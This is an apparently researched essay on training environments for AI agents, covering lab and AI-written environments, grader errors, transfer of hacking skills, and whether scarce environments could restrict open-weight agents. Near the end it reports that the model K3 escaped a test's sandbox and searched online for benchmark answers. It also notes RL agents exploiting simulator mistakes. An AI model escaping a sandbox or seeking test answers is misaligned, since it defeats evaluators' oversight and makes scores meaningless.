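A plate is a tray of small wells, each holding its own reaction. Bai and colleagues ran 96 reactions this way in eight hours to make quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. The table allows a full day per plate. But all the wells on a plate share the same temperature and timing, and one bad plate spoils 96 results. Plates also don't suit large samples or experiments in which the agent changes its plan halfway through.

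Simulation is the fastest way to get the full number of attempts. At the pace of Lorup's run, 32,000 simulated attempts would take about four days on one processor, including the weight updates. But RL could reward mixtures that score well only because of a mistake in the simulator. Repeating 1% of the attempts in the laboratory could reveal large errors, but would easily miss an error that affects only a few mixtures.

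An agent can practise on results a lab has already recorded. If the lab has measured 2,000 coatings, the agent can choose among them, and the program returns the stored measurement. The program has no result for any other coating, but a model could estimate one. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes this approach for AI research, where the experiments are training runs. A language model reads real experimental records and predicts how much a proposed change would help, so scoring a proposal takes one model call instead of a training run. But such predictions are likely to be least reliable for new ideas, which are the ones a lab most wants to test.

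Kourabi and Patel suggest splitting experiments into stages and scoring each one, so that the model gets feedback before the final result. For example, a coating agent could earn credit for an even layer on the first day. But an even layer may still rust, and a model trained on that score could get better at making smooth coatings that don't work.

### When the measurement is wrong

The 320-day figure also relies on every experiment giving a clear and correct result. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

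Modest measurement errors can ruin the training signal on hard tasks. Suppose 2% of the agent's coatings work, and the rust test gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. Then 1.8% of all attempts are genuine passes and 9.8% are false ones, so only about 16% of the passes the model learns from are real. If the lab runs each test three times and takes the majority verdict, the share rises to about 41%, provided the errors are independent, but the experiments would then take 960 days instead of 320.

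Equipment also breaks down. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on labs whose robots work around the clock but still need people to repair them. If the stations were down a fifth of the time, the original 320 days would become 400.

### What automated laboratories do with real results

Some automated labs already let AI agents choose real experiments, but an agent can improve without changes to its model's weights. *Evidence-Grounded Agentic Formulation Development in an Autonomous Laboratory* (Bannigan, 2026) tested an agent that designs mixtures to help a poorly soluble cancer drug dissolve. With the same experimental budget, 50% of its mixtures performed well, compared with 17% for an earlier statistical optimiser and 2% for a conventional experimental plan. Access to the lab's own records raised the average result on the main measure by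 34%, so a lab can get this kind of gain by organising its data well, without RL.

*LabEvolver* (2026) applies a similar approach to robots. The agent stores lessons from physical runs and uses them later, without changing the underlying model. This suits slow experiments because the agent can use a lesson after a single result, whereas GRPO needs a group of attempts.

Such successes also come from narrow setups. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that automated labs can run parts of the cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing within a particular apparatus, but haven't shown that an AI can work as a general scientist without supervision. A model trained on one apparatus might learn its quirks along with the chemistry.

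In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel described Periodic Labs' plan to have a model test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators and then in a large physical lab, whose results would serve as RL rewards. They note that the company could start with an open model. The plan came with no figures for throughput or improvement, so it can't yet show whether training on real experiments is worth the cost.

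Another company, Medra, planned a robotic biology lab that would sell experimental data to model developers. If that works, a developer without a lab could buy results much as it buys tasks today. But even at $200 per experiment, near the bottom of Kourabi and Patel's range, 64 attempts at one task would cost $12,800. That is more than six times the usual top price for a software task, which the developer can reuse as often as it likes.

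## Environments written or simulated by AI models

Most office and software work happens inside programs, and AI models can now write simple versions of those programs for about a dollar each. A human-built website replica starts at about $20,000, plus $200 for each task. Xiaomi's agents built thousands of office workspaces for MiMo-V2.6, and CyberForge's agents planted more than a thousand security flaws. If AI-written environments were as good as human-built ones, they would end the shortage for a lot of office work. But a model that writes a task also has to write its grader, which is harder than writing the program, and a bad grader can make the program and the task useless.

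### Worlds written as code and worlds played by a model

An AI model can write an environment as a program, which then runs without the model, or it can simulate the environment itself. Suppose an agent cancels order 512 in a shop environment. If the shop is a program, it changes that order in a database, and any later request shows the order as cancelled. If a language model simulates the shop, it reads each command and makes up the software's reply. There may be no database, in which case the only record of the cancelled order is the text of the exchange.

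In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey both kinds under the name "text world models", because each takes a situation and an action and returns the result as text. They recommend code when the rules are fixed and someone can write them down, as with a booking system. A language model suits worlds too open-ended to program, such as the many less popular websites.

### How Agent World Model builds a shop

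*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a system built with OpenAI's GPT-5 that produced the largest public set of environments written by AI. The system expanded a list of 100 popular website names to 1,000 scenarios. A filter kept only scenarios in which users create and change records, which included online shops but ruled out news sites.

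GPT-5 then wrote ten tasks for each scenario. An invented example is to return a blue kettle and use the refund to order a red one. The tasks came first because they determine what the software has to do. For the kettle task, GPT-5 would design a database with tables for products, orders and refunds, and fill it with sample records, including an order for a blue kettle. It would then write tools that let the agent search and change those records. The average environment has about 18 tables, 129 records, 35 tools and 2,000 lines of code. If a program crashed when the system ran it, GPT-5 got the error message and tried again, up to five times.

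Each task also gets a program that compares the database before and after the attempt. GPT-5 reads the program's findings and the record of the attempt, then gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt with a score of −1.

The model fees were about $57 per 100 environments, or about $570 for all 1,000 environments and their 10,000 tasks. A vendor would charge at least $2 million for 10,000 tasks. The $570 excludes the researchers' salaries and the GPT-5 judge, which adds about $1.80 per training step.

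### What models learned in the written worlds

The team had too little compute to use the whole collection, so it trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on 526 environments and 3,315 tasks. For comparison, it also trained them on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 playing the world. The tests were BFCLv3, which covers calls to software functions; τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. These are the percentages each model scored:

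| Test | Model size | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5 playing the world | Trained in written worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe | 8B | 6.7 | 6.1 | 11.2 |
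| MCP-Universe | 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

Models trained in environments written by an AI model did better in all nine comparisons than those trained in environments simulated by one. In four of the comparisons, training in the simulated environment left the model worse than before. The team hadn't designed its environments around any of these tests, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tools.

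The improvement was mostly on easy tasks, though. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the simplest tasks and 1.1 on the hardest. Its score on multi-turn exchanges rose only from 43.9 to 45.0. The gain on τ²-bench was more even, at 9.3 points on simple tasks and 4.5 on hard ones. On MCP-Universe, the same model still failed almost nine tasks in ten. It probably learned, in part, how to write valid tool calls, since training directly penalized invalid ones.

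Training the smallest model on 10 environments made it much worse, while training it on 100 improved it substantially and training it on 526 improved it more. Wang and colleagues think that the model overfitted to the 10 environments. But those environments contain at most 100 tasks, so the small number of tasks may also explain the damage. A study by He and colleagues varied the number of environments and the number of tasks separately, and found that the number of environments mattered more.

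### Bugs, and a grader that made most of the difference

GPT-5.1 inspected 100 of the environments and found at least one bug in 74% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83%. Many of the bugs were ordinary oversights, such as a tool that fails when a field is empty. By GPT-5.1's count, bugs made 14% of the tasks impossible.

Only about 4% of training rollouts hit a runtime error, but that figure doesn't capture silent mistakes, such as a simulated shop refunding the wrong amount without crashing. Each of the three models also never solved roughly a quarter of the training tasks. Some of these tasks are just hard, but many may be impossible.

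The choice of grader affected the results more than the bug counts would suggest. The team repeated the training in the same environments with two simpler graders, the database comparison alone and the judge alone. The 4-billion-parameter model, the smallest, gained 9.6 points on BFCLv3 with the combined grader but only 0.7 with the comparison alone, and it lost 3 points with the judge alone. The largest model made less than half of its original gain with either simpler grader. So without a good grader, a thousand environments would have helped the smallest model very little.

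The judge in that grader was also a far stronger model than the models being trained, so a developer who can't use GPT-5 may get less out of the same environments. When models judged the same 100 attempts five times each, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict on 9% of them and Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, on 24%. These rates don't count attempts that a judge got wrong all five times.

### Testing the software before anyone trains on it

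In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) put more effort into checking the software. Their system infers environments from existing collections of tasks and writes each one as a Python program. One AI agent, which can't see the code, then makes 100 tool calls, including some that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A second agent reads the code and the result and decides whether the tool behaved properly. The team dropped any environment in which fewer than 85% of calls passed, which left 191.

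Each task gets a checklist, and each item becomes a small program that inspects the final state. The score is the share of items that pass. This partial credit helps with the problem of identical scores, because two failed attempts can still score differently. An environment costs about $1.02 in model fees, three quarters of which goes to the 100 trial calls. Each of the roughly 7,000 tasks adds $0.06.

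Trial calls show that the tools work, but not that anyone can complete a particular task with them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to examine EnvScaler's environments, and it classified 57% of the tasks as impossible. However, EnvScaler is a rival to their own system, and Song and colleagues, who built EnvScaler, reported much more favourable results from their own quality review.

Training results don't settle whether EnvScaler or Agent World Model is better. EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model beat Agent World Model's on τ²-bench, by 39.4% to 33.5%, but scored only 36.8% on BFCLv3, far below the same model before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with τ²-bench, which could explain its higher score there. A simpler explanation is that EnvScaler trained its models partly on conversations with simulated users, which τ²-bench requires and Agent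 World Model leaves out.

EnvScaler also needed fewer environments to be useful. Its supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's rollouts gained the most from the first 20 environments, whereas Agent World Model's RL on 10 made the model worse. The systems differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a model that imitates good attempts has less opportunity to learn the quirks of a few badly built environments.

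*ASTRA* (2026), from the Chinese property company Beike, uses a looser check. It starts from a question with a known answer and splits it into steps. For example, to find the cost of driving from a firm's northernmost branch to its head office, an agent would need to look up the branch, the distance and the fuel price. A model writes a small tool for each lookup, and the system accepts the tool if its output contains the known answer, so a tool with the answer typed into its code would pass.

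Even so, after fine-tuning and RL, Qwen3-32B rose from 49.6% to 64.3% on BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks. The fine-tuning used separate transcripts, so the environments account for only part of the gain. Crude tools may be enough to teach a model which lookup to make next, even if they return the wrong fuel price.

### Matching the task to the learner

None of these three systems matches task difficulty to what the model in training can already do. Zeng and colleagues' RLVE does, but its puzzles are easy to make harder, by lengthening a list to be sorted or using bigger numbers in a multiplication. A server repair task has no similar quantity to increase.

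Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, have a language model rewrite the task instead. They started with 100 command-line tasks and measured the current model's pass rate on each. The system can make a task harder, easier or merely different, and can either stay with the same skills or move to neighbouring ones, which gives six options. It predicts the new pass rate p for each option and scores it by how close p is to 50%:

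F = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²))

Suppose the model passes a task 90% of the time. The system assigns an estimated pass rate of 65% to a harder version that uses the same skills, which gives that version a score of 0.75. A harder version that uses neighbouring skills gets an estimate of about 74% and a score of 0.49, while a task that is different but no harder stays at 90% and scores 0.14. The system therefore picks the harder version with the same skills. The 25-point drop is a fixed assumption, and a real rewrite might change the pass rate by much more or less.

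A model then rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and container together. The system accepts the new task only if the reference solution passes the tests, so every accepted task has at least one solution. EnvScaler's checks don't guarantee this. But the same model writes both the solution and the tests. If it writes a task about removing duplicate customers and wrongly treats two people called Maria Silva as one, the solution and the tests will both contain the mistake and the task will pass.

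After training on 100 of these tasks, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model rose from 40.0% to 49.2% on one set of command-line tests, from 23.0% to 29.4% on another, and from 73.4% to 77.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The best recipe that didn't match task difficulty to the model's ability reached 46.8%, 27.3% and 75.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having 100 working tasks. Matching their difficulty to the model added only 1.3 to 2.4 points, a lead that a second training run might not reproduce.

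### What four dollars buys

The most often quoted price for a machine-written environment, about $4, comes from *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which reports an average of $4.12. That price is for a small text game with about six possible actions and 471 lines of code. Some of the games have rules that contradict common sense, such as poison restoring health and water harming it, to test whether an agent learns from experience or just relies on the words' usual meanings.

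Of 100 game ideas, 65 produced an environment that passed every check. If the $4.12 is the cost of each attempt, a usable game costs about $6.30. One check discards a game if a weaker model consistently outscores a stronger one, on the theory that its rewards must be close to random. Zhang and colleagues built the collection mainly to measure how agents learn, and its cost is weak evidence of what an environment for training agents in accounting would cost.

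The other systems offer more useful software for less money:

| System | What one environment contains | Model fees | Main check before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | Business application, about 35 tools, ten tasks | $0.57 | The code runs without crashing |
| EnvScaler | Business application, about 19 tools | $1.02, plus $0.06 per task | 100 trial tool calls |
| Envs-FORGE | One command-line task in a container | About $0.29 | The reference solution passes the tests |
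| AutoEnv | Small text game, about six actions | $4.12 | A weaker model doesn't beat a stronger one |

The figure for Envs-FORGE assumes $10 per million tokens and excludes the rollouts used to measure pass rates. At these prices, model fees are small compared with the cost of an engineer's time. One hour at $100 costs as much as writing 175 of Agent World Model's applications.

### When a language model plays the world

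Simulating an environment with an AI model avoids having to write software for it. In an early example, Cyber-Zero (2025), simulated transcripts trained a security agent slightly better than transcripts from CTF-Dojo's real puzzles did, but it took nearly 20 times as many.

When an AI model simulates an environment, its errors often accumulate. Li and colleagues report that models trained to predict a structured text world get about 99% of single steps right. If errors are independent, a 20-step attempt has an 82% chance of containing none. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance falls to 36%. Models without special training do worse, and they become less reliable when the agent reaches situations they know little about. RL makes the agent likely to reach such situations, because it rewards whatever scores well, including behavior that scores well because the simulation is wrong.

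Environments simulated by AI models still work in some cases. The survey describes an experiment in which agents trained with RL in a simulated office scored higher on an office benchmark than agents trained with RL in the real software, perhaps because the simulation responded more consistently. It also cites a system that improved a web agent without access to real websites.

Simulated people can behave unrealistically, which is also a problem for written environments because many use a language model as the customer. One study in the survey compared 31 simulated users with 451 real participants and found that many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving. An agent trained with such customers may be unprepared for someone who changes their mind and leaves out the order number.

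*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds disturbances to its environments. Some simulated users are vague, contradict themselves or ramble, and some tools fail, cut off their output or return wrong information. At most half of the rollouts for a task include these disturbances, which increase only when the model does nearly as well with them as without.

This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 3.8 points across six noisy tests and by 1.3 points on the clean versions, compared with the same RL method in clean environments. The 3.8-point gain may overstate the benefit, because the noisy tests contain the same general kinds of disturbance as the training. The amount of noise also matters. On simulated food deliveries with disturbances, the model scored 11.8% before any training, 16.0% after clean training, 21.5% after mixed training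 and 13.3% after training in which every rollout was noisy.

This kind of noise is generic, so an agent can learn from it to retry a failed request but can't learn that one supplier's invoices always arrive with the wrong tax code.

### Can a model grade work it doesn't understand?

The main objection to AI-written environments is that if a model misunderstands a job, it will write the misunderstanding into the grader, and every agent trained on that grader will learn it. Lower token prices don't prevent this.

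Part of the answer is that the author of a task has an advantage over the agent that attempts it. To write a task about an overcharged invoice, a model only has to put a 12% discount in the contract and leave it out of the invoice. The model has the answer because it planted the error, even if it would have had difficulty finding the same error among 200 files. CyberForge's planted flaws work in a similar way. This advantage helps when a task is hard because the relevant facts are scattered, but not when it is hard to determine which answer is right, such as whether a roof repair counts as maintenance or as an investment.

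The results on unseen tests show that the graders are accurate enough to be useful for training. If they had mostly rewarded mistakes, models trained with them would hardly have improved on tests that other people wrote. Song and colleagues trained one model on the half of their environments most similar to a test and another on the least similar half, and the scores hardly differed. They conclude, reasonably, that the models learned general habits of using tools.

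This is encouraging for building generally capable agents, but less so for building specialists. If it makes little difference whether the environment resembles the test, the model learned very little from the particular rules of each simulated business. EnvScaler's smallest gains were on Tau-Bench, where an agent has to follow a company's detailed policies. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.6 points there and about 13 on each of the other two tests.

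Agent World Model, EnvScaler and ASTRA all use a stronger model to write environments for weaker ones. None tests whether a model can write sound graders for work it can't do itself. That question matters to developers who want a specialist that is better than every general model, because they can't rely on any model to supply the right answers. Many developers who start from a small open model don't face this problem yet, because a better model is available to write the tasks.

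The evidence from specialist work is worse. Nearly half of the solutions that *D3-Gym*'s machine-written graders accepted were wrong, and human reviewers rejected more than a third of the security tasks that CVE-Factory's agents had reported as finished. Stronger models will make fewer such mistakes, but in both cases finding them required people who knew the field.

### Written rules and unwritten ones

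The environments a model can build therefore depend a lot on what people have published about the work. Shops, travel bookings and software tools have help pages, technical manuals and many public discussions, and models have been trained on most of them. *ASTRA* collected documentation for 19,036 tools. Tax law and accounting standards are public too, but how a particular firm applies them usually isn't.

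Much of what makes a specialist useful is never written down. Li and colleagues cite a test in which language models tried to predict how a change would affect a company's systems, and the models often missed side effects that spread out of sight. A long-serving administrator would know about such effects, for example that closing a supplier's account also stops the warehouse from accepting returns. A model could invent a plausible company where closing the account doesn't affect returns, and an agent trained there would learn to close it.

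The same split exists within single jobs. For example, a freight company might want an agent to book lorries. A model can write the booking system, the customs forms and the rules on drivers' hours from public documents. Those documents don't cover which hauliers are unreliable in snow, or which customers will accept a delivery a day late if someone phones first, so the model can't supply that information. The grader needs it if it determines whether a booking is good.

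Getting the rules from a person may still be cheap. Suppose the company pays an experienced dispatcher $100 an hour for 40 hours to explain the rules and review a sample of the tasks. That comes to $4,000, or $8 per task for 500 tasks, and model fees add a few cents to each. The total is a small fraction of the lowest price vendors charge, though engineers would still have to turn the explanations into software. Geng and colleagues similarly spread their experts' work over many simulation tasks. Even a light review helps. When people checked and edited the ideas for AutoEnv's games, 80% of the games passed every test, compared with 60% when the ideas came straight from the model.

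The 40 hours are a guess, and the true number could be much higher, because experts often can't state a rule until they see someone break it. The dispatcher might approve the written rules in the first week and notice a missing one only after seeing that the agent has sent a refrigerated lorry over a mountain pass in January. Each missing rule requires another change to the grader and another round of training. A company that employs the dispatcher can repeat this process for as long as it needs to.

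## Whether a shortage of environments would keep open models from becoming agents

Downloading an open model doesn't give someone access to an expert, such as a dispatcher who knows which hauliers to avoid in snow. This limit could help people who want to restrict AI agents but not AI tools, meaning systems that only answer questions or produce documents on request.

The distinction between tools and agents dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed "tool AI" as a safer design. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, replied that tools raised similar problems of specification and safety. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that tools would tend to become agents, because agents are more useful.

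Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, offers a newer version, last revised in 2025, that would stop the development of AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. People would still build many other kinds of AI (Keep the Future Human, *Engineering the future*). An agent that only processes invoices might be allowed, because it is autonomous but not general. A stricter rule would ban all agents or require licenses for them.

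Open weights are a problem for the stricter rule because a company could release a model that only answers questions, and someone else could then connect it to a harness and train it to act. The rule would work only if doing this were too hard for most people.

### The case for relying on scarcity

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that expensive environments would protect a tool-only rule. People mostly imply it when they discuss the market, but the argument can be made quite strong.

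Few people build good environments. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market for specialised training data. For one recent evaluation suite, Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days each building simulated firms. At eight hours a day, that is about 10,000 to 20,000 hours of work, or $1 million to $2 million at $100 an hour. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Will Brown of Prime Intellect describes a similar shortage of skilled people and aims to end it by sharing tools more widely.

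Some small models can barely do specialist work without suitable training. IBM's Granite models, for example, scored close to zero at finding flawed files until Cisco trained them. Money doesn't always solve a shortage of training environments, because some contracts are exclusive, some procedures are unwritten, and graders are hard to get right. A regulator could therefore watch a few vendors and their customers instead of everyone who owns a graphics card.

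Dagher comes closest to making this argument openly, but does so to stop American vendors from selling to Chinese labs, and has no objection to agents themselves.

The case also depends on developers releasing models without agent training, which isn't what happens today. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, came out in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says that the lab trained it with RL across "hundreds of downstream domains". Anyone who downloads the weights already gets an agent. A tool-only rule would have to stop that training before release, and only then would the shortage of environments matter.

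### Skills that carry over from general training

A model that has never been trained in a field may still do fairly well there, because many jobs need the same basic skills, such as reading files, running commands and trying again after a failure. If training in these skills carries over, withholding the environments for one field won't keep agents out of it.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested how well open models perform security tasks without extra training. They ran twelve configurations of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. Some configurations differed only in the numerical precision at which the model was stored. Each made three attempts at ten CyberGym tasks, in which an agent reads a program and a description of a known flaw and has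 to demonstrate it.

The models succeeded in 211 of 360 runs, or 59%. Two of the ten tasks accepted almost any answer, and excluding them, the models succeeded in 143 of 288 runs, or 50%. On the four hardest tasks, they succeeded in only 27 of 144 runs.

Newer models did better on those four tasks. Qwen3.5 succeeded in 7% of runs, Qwen3.6 in 33% and Qwen3.8 in 50%. The last two figures come from 24 runs each, so the difference between them could be chance. But the improvement since Qwen3.5 suggests that a user can get a better security agent just by downloading the next release.

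This doesn't prove that skills transfer, because Alibaba may have included security tasks in its own training. A direct test requires training one copy of a model in the field and another outside it, then comparing them. CVE-Factory ran such a test by fine-tuning one copy of Qwen3-32B on security repairs and another on general command-line work. Lorup's two laboratory runs allow a similar comparison.

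The largest such test was a by-product of Moonshot's safety work. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the RL mix. It removed both for the public release but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts per task. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3, the previous model, had solved 33.3%.

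The last column of the table shows how much of the improvement remained when the training left out the field being tested:

| Field tested | Starting score | Trained elsewhere | Trained in the field too | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing disclosed flaws (CVE-Factory) | 5.3% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 54% |
| Exploiting disclosed flaws (Moonshot) | 33.3% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 83% |
| Comparing lab measurement methods (Lorup) | 14.1% | 12.5% | 32.8% | None |

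CVE-Factory's last score comes from a model trained only on security repairs. The 83% for Moonshot probably overstates the transfer, because the filter may have missed some security material and K3 may have learned from such material before the extra training began. Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the test.

Still, general training seems to help a lot when the new field also involves code and a command line, and much less when it requires judgement specific to that field. A tool-only rule therefore couldn't rely on a shortage of security tasks to keep open models from finding flaws. It might work better for tasks that depend on unfamiliar rules, such as a firm's own accounting policies.

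Long operations are another partial exception. The British and American government institutes that test AI models had K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished once in ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack.

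According to the security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the gap with the leading models appears to lie more in staying coherent and recovering from setbacks over a long operation than in basic knowledge. García-Carrasco and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. In almost every run they examined, the model identified the right part of the program, and the failures came later, when it had to turn its diagnosis into a working result. Environments for long tasks are still hard to build, so scarcity may slow open models most in this kind of work. But Irregular also notes that this gap may be narrowing on some long tasks.

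### Copying a model that has already trained

A developer without an environment can also train its model to imitate one that trained in an environment. Imitation supplied more than two thirds of the gain in Xiaomi's small-model experiment, and it is common practice. Fortune (2026) reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Since a developer can run an open model on its own machines, no provider can monitor or refuse its requests. A new tool-only rule would also come too late for open models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them.

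Providers of closed models have more control, since they can block requests on sensitive subjects. The Decoder suggests this may explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than expected from its general scores. On ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American institute CAISI and its British counterpart ran those American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions refuse advanced hacking requests. If K3 learned mostly from the public version of Anthropic's Claude, as American officials allege, it would have seen few good examples of hacking.

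That explanation is The Decoder's inference, and the institutes didn't test it. Even if it is right, the protection didn't last long. Three months after K3's release, K3.1 Pro solved far more exploit tasks than K3 on Moonshot's test, even without the security material. Moonshot apparently overcame much of K3's weakness on these tasks with more training of its own.

Distillation is more limited when the knowledge is private. No existing model can produce transcripts that reflect a freight company's unwritten rules, because no model has learned them. The stronger model also needs software to act on while the developer records it. A language model can simulate that software, but Cyber-Zero needed far more transcripts with this approach. Developers can therefore use distillation to get around exclusive contracts for common kinds of work much more easily than to get around companies' secrecy.

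### Benchmarks that double as training sets

Developers can use the same environment to train an agent or to test one, so safety researchers who publish a test of dangerous abilities may also be publishing a way to train agents in those abilities.

The usual objection to using benchmarks as training environments is that they contain too few tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* puts a typical agent benchmark at a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is enough to measure a model but "nowhere near enough" to train one with RL. Many of those tasks would also be too easy or too hard for a particular model.

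This reply was stronger before AI models could rewrite tasks. Envs-FORGE rewrites tasks for about $0.29 each, so a developer could turn a benchmark of 300 tasks into 3,000 for under $1,000, although the variants might repeat any mistakes in the original graders. Some benchmarks, such as Zapier's and CyberGym, are already large enough.

Researchers often publish transcripts too. García-Carrasco and colleagues released theirs so that others could check the results, but a developer could also use the successful ones for fine-tuning. The added risk is probably small here, because much of the underlying material was already public. It would be larger for transcripts from a test of long network attacks, where public environments are rare.

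Testers have their own reason to keep tasks private, since a score means little once a model has trained on the test. Models can also search for the answers, as K3 did in August 2026 when it escaped from a test's sandbox and looked for a benchmark's answers online. Safety testers and a regulator who wants environments to be scarce therefore share some interests, at least until other researchers ask to check the tests.

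### What if better environments are already part of the trend?

A rule that relied on a scarcity of environments could fail if good ones suddenly became cheap. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post for Redwood Research gives some reasons not to expect a sudden change. Greenblatt thinks AI progress looks steady because it is the sum of many separate advances, each of which seems like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Better environments probably drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Labs will keep improving them, and without that, progress would slow.

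Greenblatt counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that broke the trend: deep learning at scale and, less certainly, large-scale training on text. At that rate, another is possible in any given year but unlikely.

The most serious counterargument is that AI models will soon build the environments themselves. Greenblatt expected models to help people for some time before they could do most of the work alone, so the benefit would arrive gradually. Engineers might take a few days to build a good new type of environment. Greenblatt guessed that a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time to build one, and that models were around three years from reaching that level. A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked why the forecast didn't give more weight to AI help with environments, since it could let models improve themselves. Greenblatt allowed for such a loop but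 expected it to start slowly.

A year later, Xiaomi's agents built thousands of office environments. That looks faster than three years, although Xiaomi's engineers designed the process the agents followed. Mercor's chief executive says the company now spends more on tokens than on its employees, so AI apparently does much of the work even at a vendor known for its human experts.

If Greenblatt is right, the shortage of environments would protect a tool-only rule less each year, though the rule probably wouldn't fail suddenly. Regulators would have to keep checking which agents a small team could build, because no single event would show that the shortage had stopped protecting the rule.

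Greenblatt also argues that when a lab moves effort into environments, it takes that effort from something nearly as productive. The same reasoning suggests that a large lab that lost access to vendors' environments could spend the money on its next best option and lose little. A small firm that wants one specialist agent has fewer alternatives, so restrictions on sales would probably hurt it more, which is the opposite of what a government worried mainly about the most capable agents would want.

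### Keeping sensitive tasks private

A government could also try to make environments scarcer, most simply by asking researchers and companies not to publish tasks that teach dangerous skills. Some, such as Cisco, already withhold tasks.

Withholding training environments can't do much when the tasks involve single software flaws, because the raw material is public. If somebody withheld 1,000 repair tasks, another team working at the pace of CVE-Factory's agents could build replacements in about 800 hours of agent time, or eight hours with 100 agents working at once, though people would still have to review the results. Withholding should work better for simulated company networks, which take inside knowledge and far more effort to build.

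Defenders could lose a lot if public tasks disappeared, because the tasks that teach an agent to find a flaw also help to train agents that repair it. Without public tasks, a hospital or a small software firm that can't send its code to an outside provider would have to use whatever open agent somebody else had trained.

If tests were private, evaluators could not check one another's work. The Qwen study was possible because CyberGym is public, and anyone who read the published details could notice that two passes were nearly automatic. With a private test, the public would have to trust the owner to find and report such faults. A government institute could share sensitive tasks with approved researchers, but it would have to decide who qualifies.

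### Checking who buys environments

Dagher proposes extending a US Justice Department programme that has restricted sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China and some other countries since 2025. It would also cover AI training data made to order, including RL environments. Vendors could not sell this data to listed Chinese developers. Before any other sale, they would have to find out who owns the customer and what the data will train, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs.

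Enforcement looks feasible, because each vendor has only a handful of large customers. Whistleblowers could also collect 10% to 30% of the penalties under existing law, and the industry has tens of thousands of contractors who could come forward. Dagher admits that some data would still get through, but he compares this to chip smuggling and argues that raising Chinese labs' costs is still worthwhile.

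A similar system could support a tool-only rule if vendors asked whether the customer had a licence to build agents. But it would leave large gaps. Dagher exempts open-source environments, partly to avoid conflicts with free-speech protections, so the 198,000 public software tasks would stay available. Vendor checks would also miss companies that build their own environments. And a rule in one country can't bind vendors elsewhere, including the Chinese data companies that would gain customers.

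TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that Chinese officials are also considering export controls on AI models and training data, but are still consulting companies. China produces most of the best open models, so a limit on releasing weights could affect foreign developers much more than a limit on selling environments.

For defenders, the main burden of buyer checks would be time and paperwork. A large bank could prove who owns it and explain why it wants a simulated network. But a vendor with nine employees might decide that selling to a small security firm isn't worth the work of checking it, especially if a mistake could lead to prosecution. Independent evaluators have the same problem, since they need realistic environments but buy few of them. An exemption for accredited testers would help, but it would favour established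 institutes over new ones.

### Removing material before release

Moonshot's approach acts on the model itself, so it works even if every environment stays public. The company announced it as fears grew that autonomous AI could speed up hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

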